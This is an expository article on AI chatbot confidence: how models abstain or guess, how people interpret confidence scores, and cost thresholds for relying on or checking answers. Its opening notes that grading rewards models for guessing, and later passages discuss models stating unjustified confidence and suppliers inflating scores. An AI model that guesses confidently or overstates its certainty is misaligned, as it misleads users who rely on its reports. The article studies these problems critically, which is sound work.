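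Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary grading makes guessing the best strategy, but they did not train models under different grading rules to measure the effect. Other parts of training could also contribute to guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers they agree with. Better grading would not remove either preference.

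### Recognising unfamiliar names

Models have some internal information about what they don't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for it in two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features were active mainly when the text contained a well-known name, and others mainly when it contained a name the model couldn't recognise. The features that worked best across different types of name were in the models' middle layers.

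*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains how to find such features. Researchers collect known names, such as Harry Potter, and invented ones, such as Jaime Vasquez, and record the model's activity at the last token of each name. They then score each feature by how well it separates the two lists.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the thing named. For example, it might recognise a famous cathedral but have no information about when the cathedral got its organ. Familiarity with the name could contribute to confident errors if it makes the model more willing to answer, though the separation of the two lists doesn't show that this happens.

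Mazzaccara and colleagues tested whether features like these affect a model's answers. In Qwen3-4B, they identified 20 features that were more active when a story left the question open and that made words such as "might" more likely. They strengthened these features in 34 stories where the model's answer had been wrongly certain, and the new answer expressed doubt in 32. When they suppressed the features in stories where the model's answer had correctly expressed doubt, the share of answers expressing doubt fell from 99% to 0%. Changing random features had no such effect.

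The researchers conclude that certainty is this model's default and that a small group of features has to override it. Strengthening the same features also changed 30 of 82 wrong definite answers to "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings on the five-point scale. In these tests, they strengthened the features only where they already knew the model was wrong. When they did the same for questions about whether probable and improbable events were possible, some answers about the probable events moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain". A supplier that kept the features strengthened could therefore cause the model to express needless doubt.

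### How well current models abstain

A model that often answers "I don't know" may be detecting when it lacks the answer, or it may abstain readily on all questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tried to separate the two with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. One version of each question offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other version replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models, set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times.

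When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained and GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the three Claude models on 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

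A model that doesn't know the answer should abstain on both versions of a question, so its abstentions can increase only on questions it can answer, and a small increase isn't always a failure. But Astra's results suggest a weakness even on the questions it can answer. Its overall score implies that it answered about 34% of the questions correctly when the right answer was available. When the right answer was missing, Astra still chose a wrong one on 26%. So it apparently switched to a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on most of the questions it had answered correctly. Some of the questions may be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them.

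*FinCutBench* (2026) compared forced answers with voluntary ones on 1,800 financial questions from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times with four options and three times with "I don't know" as an extra choice.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | "I don't know" when allowed | Right when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
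| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

All five models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, so their abstentions carried some information about which questions they could get right. Astra was almost always right when it answered, but it answered in only about 190 of its 5,400 responses (3.6%). For every 100 questions, its abstentions avoided about 46 wrong answers and gave up about 50 right ones. That trade is worthwhile if mistakes do serious harm, but not if any better-than-chance guess would help.

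The two tests also show how much abstention depends on the questions. Sol abstained on 0.2% of the Arctic questions and 87.4% of the financial ones, while Terra abstained on none of the Arctic questions and 63.7% of the financial ones. Recent dates in the financial questions may have indicated to the models that their information was out of date, while a question about an obscure sea ice finding may contain no such clue. The instructions also differed between the tests. A supplier's abstention rate on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

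Reasoning before answering may make models less willing to abstain, though not in every case. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Ren and colleagues' results partly agree. On mathematics, a large Qwen3 model scored 85% for recognising its own limits without reasoning, and the version that reasons scored 0%. The researchers suggest that such models learn to expect every problem to have a solution. But a smaller Qwen3 model improved from 55% to 65% on factual questions with reasoning on, and Astra abstained on most of the Arctic questions at high reasoning effort.

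A user can run a small test of her own by making up a few plausible village churches and asking the chatbot when each got its organ. *PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that don't exist and finds that their behaviour on these reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones. *AbstentionBench* mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones so that a model can't do well by declining everything. For the same reason, she should include some real churches whose organ dates she already knows.

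## How people read confidence scores

A chatbot dates a church organ to 1871 and shows "85% confidence" under the date. Even an accurate score helps the user only if she understands it and uses it to decide what to do. People interpret such scores in several ways, and they also judge how sure a system is when it shows no score.

### What people take 85% to mean

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used AI tools at least weekly. In hour-long sessions, they showed each person mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with its confidence given as a label, a percentage or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant.

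Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several people switched between meanings during the interview without seeming to notice.

The meaning a user picks affects what she is likely to do next.

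| What she takes 85% to mean | What she is likely to do | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Accept it if she can afford to be wrong about one time in seven, and otherwise check | The score may not match past accuracy |
| 85% of the answer is right | Trust most of it and look for the weak part | The main claim may be the wrong part |
| The answer follows its source closely | Judge the source instead of the answer | The source may be wrong or out of date |
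| The system has checked the answer | Stop checking | Nobody may have checked it |

The interviewees described only what they took the scores to mean. The likely actions are inferences from those meanings, although Warren and colleagues also expect a user who reads 85% as "already verified" to check too little.

For a long answer, the first two readings can lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Suppose the chatbot writes a paragraph with ten facts about the organ. If 85% is the chance that the whole paragraph is right, the paragraph probably contains no mistakes. If each fact has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 20% (0.85¹⁰).

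Products calculate their confidence scores in different ways, so a user can't work out what a score means from the word "confidence" alone. The interviewees noticed this problem and often asked what the scores were based on. There were eight interviewees, all between 16 and 29 years old. Their answers show that these readings exist, but the sample is too small to show how common each one is.

### How much a score changes people's judgement

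Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. The share who said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident ranged from 79% for health advice to 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 1.4% said they always did.

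The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water it every day. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only icons for sources. The rest saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence with the source icons.

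People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped almost completely. These averages don't show how either group's ratings compare with those of people who saw no indicator.

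The correctness of the answer affected ratings almost exactly as much as the confidence indicator did, with averages of 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and the indicator that influenced them was unrelated to correctness. High confidence also raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones, with no significant interaction between confidence and correctness.

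People rated answers about the drug slightly lower than the other answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators matter less for medical questions, but the gap in accuracy ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence answers did not vary significantly by topic. The lower ratings may just reflect general caution about medical advice.

The study's design probably made the indicators' effect look smaller than it would be in daily use. Each participant saw only one example, so nobody could compare an answer marked 85% with one marked 30%, or learn how often answers with either score were right. Participants also had no decision to make and nothing at stake. With a real chatbot, a low score might stand out among dozens of high ones. But repeated use could weaken the effect if users learned that the scores were not very informative.

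### Trust after a confident error

The interviewees expected to find a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable. A wrong answer with low confidence would at least have come with a warning. But they saw a wrong answer with high confidence as a serious failure, and one said, "I would probably not use AI again."

Even a well-calibrated system will make some confident errors. One such error is weak evidence against its scores, but it may be enough to make a user stop using the system.

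In the experiment, Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust again. On the five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence, so whether the answer was right affected trust far more than the confidence score did.

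These figures are changes in trust, so part of the larger fall may come from a higher starting point. Suppose Anna rates her trust in a chatbot at 4 out of 5 after a confident answer, and Ben rates his at 3.8 after a hesitant one. If both ratings drop to 2 when they learn that the answer was wrong, Anna's has fallen further, but she and Ben now trust the chatbot equally. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

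Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may be preferable, because users mind a confident error more than a hesitant right answer. But a system that understates its confidence gives users a reason to reject good answers, and would also make a low score less useful as a warning.

Trust can also take time to recover. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment in which people trusted an AI less and less as its advice got worse. When the advice improved again, their trust did not return to its original level. The researchers had also told people to be sceptical, but this hardly changed how they used the advice, and they reacted far more to the errors they noticed. More specific warnings, such as giving an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, may work better.

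### People's estimates and the model's own confidence

Many chatbots show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by how the chatbot explains it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Each of 122 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence scores, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For exam questions with four options, the model's score was the token probability of the chosen letter, and for trivia it was the probability of "True" when the model reviewed its answer.

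The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Model's own score | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to people. One reason may be the order in which the models worked. On the exam questions, each model chose an answer and then explained it in reply to a second prompt, so the explanation argued for that answer even if the model had given another option nearly the same probability.

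People also overestimated how often the answers were right, which may be partly due to how the questions were selected. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, including many with low-confidence answers, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would be overconfident on such a set. That expectation can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because expecting too much of every answer would not change how they ranked the answers.

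People who believed they knew the subject didn't do much better either. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers controlled the wording by having the models begin each explanation with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some explanations were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (typically 34), and some consisted only of the phrase and the answer. Another 179 people then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

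People rated an answer as more likely to be correct when the model expressed more confidence, and also when it wrote more. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the confidence phrase alone, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. A user who feels more certain after reading a long explanation may therefore be responding to its length.

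To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own score, the researchers then kept only the responses where it did, such as those where the model said "I am not sure" and had a low score. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. They were generally still less well calibrated than the model's own scores.

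The improvement comes from selecting responses afterwards, so no participant used a system whose wording reliably matched its score. Someone who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording, which could make the improvement larger. The models are also old, so the gaps in the table may differ for current ones. The preference for longer explanations comes from readers, so a newer model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

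On the exam questions, people also had to choose an option themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person knows the subject or can look the answer up.

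### Words and numbers

Participants in that experiment understood the order of the phrases, since their estimates for "somewhat sure" fell between those for "sure" and "not sure". But the order doesn't determine what probability each phrase stands for. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in what they mean by phrases such as "very confident".

People interpret words like "likely" differently, which can easily lead to mistakes. Suppose a user reads in a chatbot's answer that pharmacies are "likely" to be open on a public holiday, and 60% of them are. If the user takes "likely" to mean 90%, they will expect one in ten to be closed, but four in ten will be. Both 60% and 90% can be ordinary meanings of "likely".

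Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, especially for health questions. One said he would want the number to be 100% if his own health were involved. Others thought percentages were vague unless the chatbot explained how it had worked them out. In the experiment, people initially had slightly less trust in chatbots that showed percentages than in those that showed labels. That isn't necessarily a fault in percentages, because even "85%" makes it clearer than "high confidence" that the answer may be wrong.

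People disagree about which percentages count as high confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high and another treated it as medium. They used the labels "high", "medium" and "low" in their own experiment because people may react differently to the same number. But the supplier of a label still has to decide where "high" begins. An advantage of percentages is that anyone with a record of past answers can test them. Showing users both, such as "high confidence (85–95%)", is probably best, because the words are easy to take in and the numbers make their meaning precise.

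When a language model expresses doubt unprompted, its words can be less informative than the same words from a careful person. Suppose a system hedges as often as the models that Sadi and colleagues tested (in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones) and gets 70% of its answers right. An answer with a hedge such as "I think" then has a 49% chance of being wrong, so the hedge is a useful warning. An answer without one has a 27% chance of being wrong, hardly less than the 30% for all answers, so the lack of a hedge is only weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

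Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's expressions of doubt changed how much people trusted and relied on it, but the effect depended heavily on the wording. So a supplier can't assume that one way of saying "I'm not sure" will work as well as another.

### Confidence that people infer without a score

When a person answers quickly, it is often a sign of confidence. If a neighbour answers "1871" at once, she probably remembers the date, but if she pauses, she may be guessing. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied whether people judge AI systems the same way.

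In most of the seven experiments, participants watched a chooser pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they estimated the chooser's confidence from 0 to 100. They believed that some choices came from another person and others from a robot or a computer algorithm. In fact, the same procedure generated both sets, with the same accuracy and response times.

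The participants considered how hard the task was, whether the choice was right and how long it took. In an interview reported in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Colombatto said that people thought a person or AI was more confident when it responded quickly or seemed to find the choice easy. But participants also consistently thought the AI was more confident than the person, even though the two behaved identically. This difference also appeared in a general knowledge quiz, and was smaller when the task was to identify emotions.

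The last experiment changed participants' beliefs about each chooser's ability, and the results indicated that these beliefs helped cause the difference. Participants seem to reason that AI is good at this kind of task, that those who are good at a task are usually sure of their answers, and that the AI must therefore be sure. Each step is plausible, but together they let people attribute confidence to a system that has given no sign of it.

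The participants estimated how confident the chooser was, not whether the choice was right. An observer can think someone is very sure but wrong. The AI in these experiments was a simple image classifier or an imitation of human behaviour, and the researchers planned the first study in 2022, so the results may not carry over exactly to today's chatbots.

Speed is an especially poor guide with chatbots. Response time depends on the length of the reply and how busy the company's computers are, and a language model can produce a false date as quickly as a true one. A model that reasons before answering may take longer over a hard question, so a delay can be somewhat informative, but only to a user who knows how that model normally behaves.

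### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A fluent answer can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

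In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people declined 35% of the questions without the AI's advice and 1% when it appeared automatically, so the effect didn't depend on choosing to consult the AI.

The researchers also tested whether money would make people more careful. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results of the third study, in which the researchers reminded these groups of the payments before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

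| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The wrong advice lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Payments made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and get more answers right, but people with the AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Under the payment rule, an average participant with access to the AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

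In the second study, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payments, the average was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. People without the AI got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with it got 10% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. Any very low ratings on questions that people declined to answer can't explain the difference in confidence. People without the AI declined only 17% of the questions, and even if they had rated all of those at zero, their average for the remaining answers would be about 36.

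Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues may have been sensible to rely on the AI, because they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has some reason to trust it on the next one. She can be reasonably confident and still be wrong, as Smith was when he believed that Jones still owned a Ford. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that people could not have been sensibly relying on a good tool because the AI was nearly always wrong.

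Still, people asked for the advice less and gave more right answers when mistakes cost them money, even though the advice was the same with and without payments. This suggests that some of them had doubts they weren't acting on when nothing was at stake, and could have judged the questions better than they did.

The experiments don't estimate how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Several newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, and nobody has shown whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right. IBM's news site, Think, also notes in an interview with Capraro that the study offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would help.

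### The case for and against showing scores

A confidence score can help users choose which answers to check. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said confidence would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". Fregosi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more willing to trust advice scored above 80% and more sceptical of advice scored below 60%, which helped them see when following the advice was risky.

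In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the effect of a confidence label depended heavily on whether it fit the answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles.

For eight puzzles, either right advice was labeled high confidence or wrong advice was labeled low confidence, and the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. For seven puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The advice for the other five was labeled medium confidence.

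Mismatched labels made people more likely to reject right advice and to accept wrong advice. People who had been wrong at first rejected the AI's right advice more often than they accepted it when it came with low confidence, and the reverse was true when it came with high confidence. People who had been right at first usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong, but they gave it up more often if the wrong advice came with high confidence.

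The researchers call the matching labels "well-calibrated", but the labels do much more than calibration requires. They are high for every right answer and low for every wrong one, and no real score separates the two perfectly. In the calibrated record of a thousand answers, calling 90% "high" and 35% "low" would give matching labels to 580 of the 700 answers with those scores and mismatched labels to 120. The figures of 20 points and 2 points are therefore for an ideal score and a reversed one, and a real system would fall somewhere in between.

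Evidence also suggests that warnings of doubt can make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite a study that showed people a model's answers with the uncertain parts highlighted. People relied less on wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

Wording and labels had clear effects in two of the three experiments, where people saw many answers with different levels of confidence and had to give a probability or make a choice. The objection that people ignore scores rests mainly on the small differences in the third experiment, by Warren and colleagues, in which people rated one screenshot. A user with a real decision is more like the people in the first two experiments, so she is more likely to be influenced by a score than those who rated the screenshot. This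 increases both the danger of a poor score and the usefulness of a good one.

On balance, the evidence supports showing a score if the supplier has tested that it separates right answers from wrong ones and the display explains what the number means. "Of past answers with this score, 85% were right" is much harder to misread as a sign that the system has checked its work. A score that fails such a test is probably worse than none, because people may accept wrong answers when it is high and reject good ones when it is low. Fregosi and colleagues attached a label to every piece of advice, so their experiment can't show how people would have done without labels.

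Suppliers may also be tempted to inflate confidence scores. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The gap was much smaller between advice with a matching label (2.21) and advice with a reversed one (2.09). A company that relied on users' ratings would therefore learn that users like confidence, but very little about whether the confidence was justified.

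## Deciding whether to rely on an answer, check it or set it aside

A 90% chance of being right may be enough for an actor's name but far too low for a drug dose. A confidence score doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, so the user has to judge that, along with how much effort a check would take.

### Two thresholds

Suppose checking an answer costs c and always reveals whether it is right, while an unnoticed error costs L. The unit can be money, minutes or anything else, as long as it is the same for both. If the answer has a probability p of being right, relying on it costs (1 − p) × L on average, and checking it costs c. Relying is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which gives the first rule:

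Rely without checking only if p > 1 − c ÷ L

Only the ratio matters. If a mistake would cost 40 times as much as a check, the threshold is 97.5%.

Sometimes the user can't check. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains her G, acting on a wrong one costs her L, and doing nothing leaves her where she was. Acting then brings in p × G − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero under the second rule:

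Act only if p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a wrong answer would cost four times what a right one would gain, the threshold is 80%.

When a user can rely on an answer, check it or set it aside, some answers aren't worth checking. Suppose a check loses her 5 (c), acting on a right answer gains her 50 (G) and acting on a wrong one loses her 200. If p is the chance that the answer is right, checking gains her p × 50 − 5 on average, because she acts only on answers that pass. She should therefore set aside answers with less than a 10% chance of being right (c ÷ G), check those between 10% and 97.5%, and rely on the rest. If a check lost her more than 40, it would never be the best choice, and she should use the second rule, with its threshold of 80%.

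### The thresholds applied to a thousand answers

In the calibrated record of a thousand answers, 500 have a score of 90%. If a check costs 5 and an error costs 200, the threshold for relying on an answer is 97.5%, so the user should check these 500. Relying on them would cost her an average of 20 per answer, compared with 5 for a check. If an error costs only 30, the threshold is 83.3%. Relying on them then costs an average of 3 per answer, which is less than a check, so she can skip the check.

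The table shows the total cost of four ways of handling the whole record. The fourth also uses the topic of each answer, because answers with a 90% confidence score were right 95% of the time on common topics and 70% of the time on rare ones.

| What the user does | Total if an error costs 200 | Total if an error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on every answer | 60,000 | 9,000 |
| Checks every answer | 5,000 | 5,000 |
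| Relies on answers scored 90%, checks the rest | 12,500 | 4,000 |
| Relies on answers scored 90% on common topics, checks the rest | 7,000 | 3,600 |

When an error costs 30, the score saves the user 1,000 compared with checking everything, and knowing the topic saves another 400. Neither helps her when an error costs 200, because even 95% is below her threshold.

Suppose the developer displays 99% beside the 500 answers. A user who loses 200 per error relies on them and loses 10,000 through the 50 errors, when checking all 500 would have cost 2,500. A user who loses 30 per error would also have relied on them at 90%, so the inflated score doesn't change her decision. When each check costs 5, the inflated score misleads anyone who loses between 50 and 500 per error.

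A user with a record of graded answers can choose a cut-off without assuming that the displayed percentages are accurate, by trying several on those answers and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes this method for a system that uses a model's score to decide whether to pass a question to another model. On the record above, the method would show that relying on answers shown with 99% confidence is a bad idea when errors cost 200.

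### Chow's reject option

Both rules are special cases of one that the engineer C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. Wear and poor printing can make a character hard to identify, and a machine that is allowed to reject such a character can leave it to a person. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each possible outcome and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected penalty. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates of the best possible system.

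Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give the ratio behind Chow's threshold as (w_r − w_c) ÷ (w_e − w_c), where the three costs are those of rejecting, being right and being wrong. The system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below this ratio. If rejecting costs c, being right costs nothing and being wrong costs L, the ratio is c ÷ L, which is the first rule. If rejecting costs nothing and being right "costs" −G, it is G ÷ (G + L), which is the second. (The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, to stop rewarding guesses, follow the same formula.)

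Guan and colleagues point out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But an exact figure matters less to the user when the score is far from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

### When the check is imperfect

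A check that catches only half the errors is half as useful as one that catches them all. With a loss of 5 per check and 200 per error, this lowers the confidence needed to rely on an answer without checking it from 97.5% to 95%.

False alarms are another problem, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a program flags 90% of wrong citations and 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 citations are wrong, it flags 270 wrong ones and 70 right ones, so most flags are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 9 wrong ones and 99 right ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares programs that verify citations, finds that paying a language model to do this is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, where either many citations are wrong to begin with or a person reviews the flags afterwards. Simpler rule-based programs cost about a hundredth as much.

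### Combining the signals

A user may have evidence besides the score, such as the answers she got by asking the question several times, or signs that the system lacks the information.

| Signals | What may be going on | Check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High score, stable answers | The system has the fact, or it has learned a mistake that it repeats | An outside source, if an error would be costly; asking again adds little |
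| High score, unstable answers | The score reflects something other than accuracy, or the question has several right answers | Make the question more specific, then look up the point on which the answers differ |
| Low score, stable answers | The score is too low, perhaps because it is split between wordings, or the system keeps making the same doubtful guess | A quick look-up of that one answer, or the past accuracy of answers with similar scores |
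| Signs of ignorance, such as a date for an invented church | The system lacks the fact or part of the document | Find a source or supply the missing pages before asking again |

A high score and stable answers may not be two separate pieces of evidence. In the record of a thousand answers, 450 of the 700 right ones and 50 of the 300 wrong ones have a score of 90%. Suppose 80% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones are stable. If stability were unrelated to the score within each of these two groups, 360 right answers and about 12 wrong ones would have both signals, and an answer with both would be right 97% of the time.

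But a model tends to repeat the answers to which it gives a high probability, so the two signals overlap. If all 500 answers scored 90% are stable, stability adds no information, and an answer with both signals is still right 90% of the time. A user who pays 5 for a check and 100 for an error should check any answer that is less than 95% likely to be right, including these. If she treats the signals as independent, she will overestimate the answers' accuracy and skip checks that she needs. A supplier can measure the accuracy directly by counting how many past answers with both signals were right.

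### Checking outside the system

An outside check can bring in information that the model didn't use, such as the parish records or the rest of the distribution agreement. A user can also test some answers without a source, for example by multiplying two proposed factors or running code on a case with a known result. Unlike a score, a check can show her whether the particular answer she received is wrong, and it may also give her the right one.

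The source used to check an answer has to be independent of the one the chatbot used. In the experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of those who trusted chatbots most went back to the chatbot that had given them the answer.

### Do scores lead people to check the right answers?

Many people already consider the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One said he or she was likelier to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact. (Far fewer people said they always checked in Warren and colleagues' survey, so such figures clearly depend on whom researchers ask and how.)

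It is less clear whether a score improves these choices. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer. One group saw no scores, another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the doubtful words highlighted.

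None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without scores and 62% to 65% with them. The single score didn't significantly change how often people checked, either. People who saw it reported searching the web more often when the model was wrong (53%) than when it was right (38%), but the group without scores showed a smaller difference in the same direction (57% and 48%), so the score may not have caused the pattern.

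People checked less when they saw a score for each step of the reasoning. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they also searched less. The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper also gives this group rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, and the overall rate can't be higher than both. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display let people judge the answer without outside help. If so, it gave them a reason to stop looking but didn't make them more accurate. Both the single score and the step scores were the model's own stated confidence, so more reliable scores might have had a better effect.

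A more specific warning can help people make good use of a limited number of checks. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people each reviewed two long chatbot answers for a teammate and had five checks available per answer. In one answer, each sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, a program called U-Lens listed the most doubtful points in order, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it.

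With the labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements with no errors. With U-Lens, they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 73% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also left out answers that were nearly free of errors, where a list of doubtful points would have led people to check more statements that had no errors.

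Six of the 18 participants were concerned that U-Lens interrupted their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text, where an error with a high confidence score would appear. Another participant avoided asking the model that had written the answer, because it might "force an explanation that it is correct".

### When the user knows something the system doesn't

The two rules treat p as the chance that the answer is right given everything the user knows, not just the score. People do give weight to their own view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 people first gave an answer that differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least sure of their own and 36% when they had been most sure.

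In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that even perfectly calibrated scores can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. They assume that she never trusts an answer less because its score is higher. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a user keeps a record of 200 answers, noting whether she believes or doubts each one before she sees its score.

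| Score | Right when she believes it | Right when she doubts it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 |
| 60% | 32 of 50 (64%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 60 of 100 |

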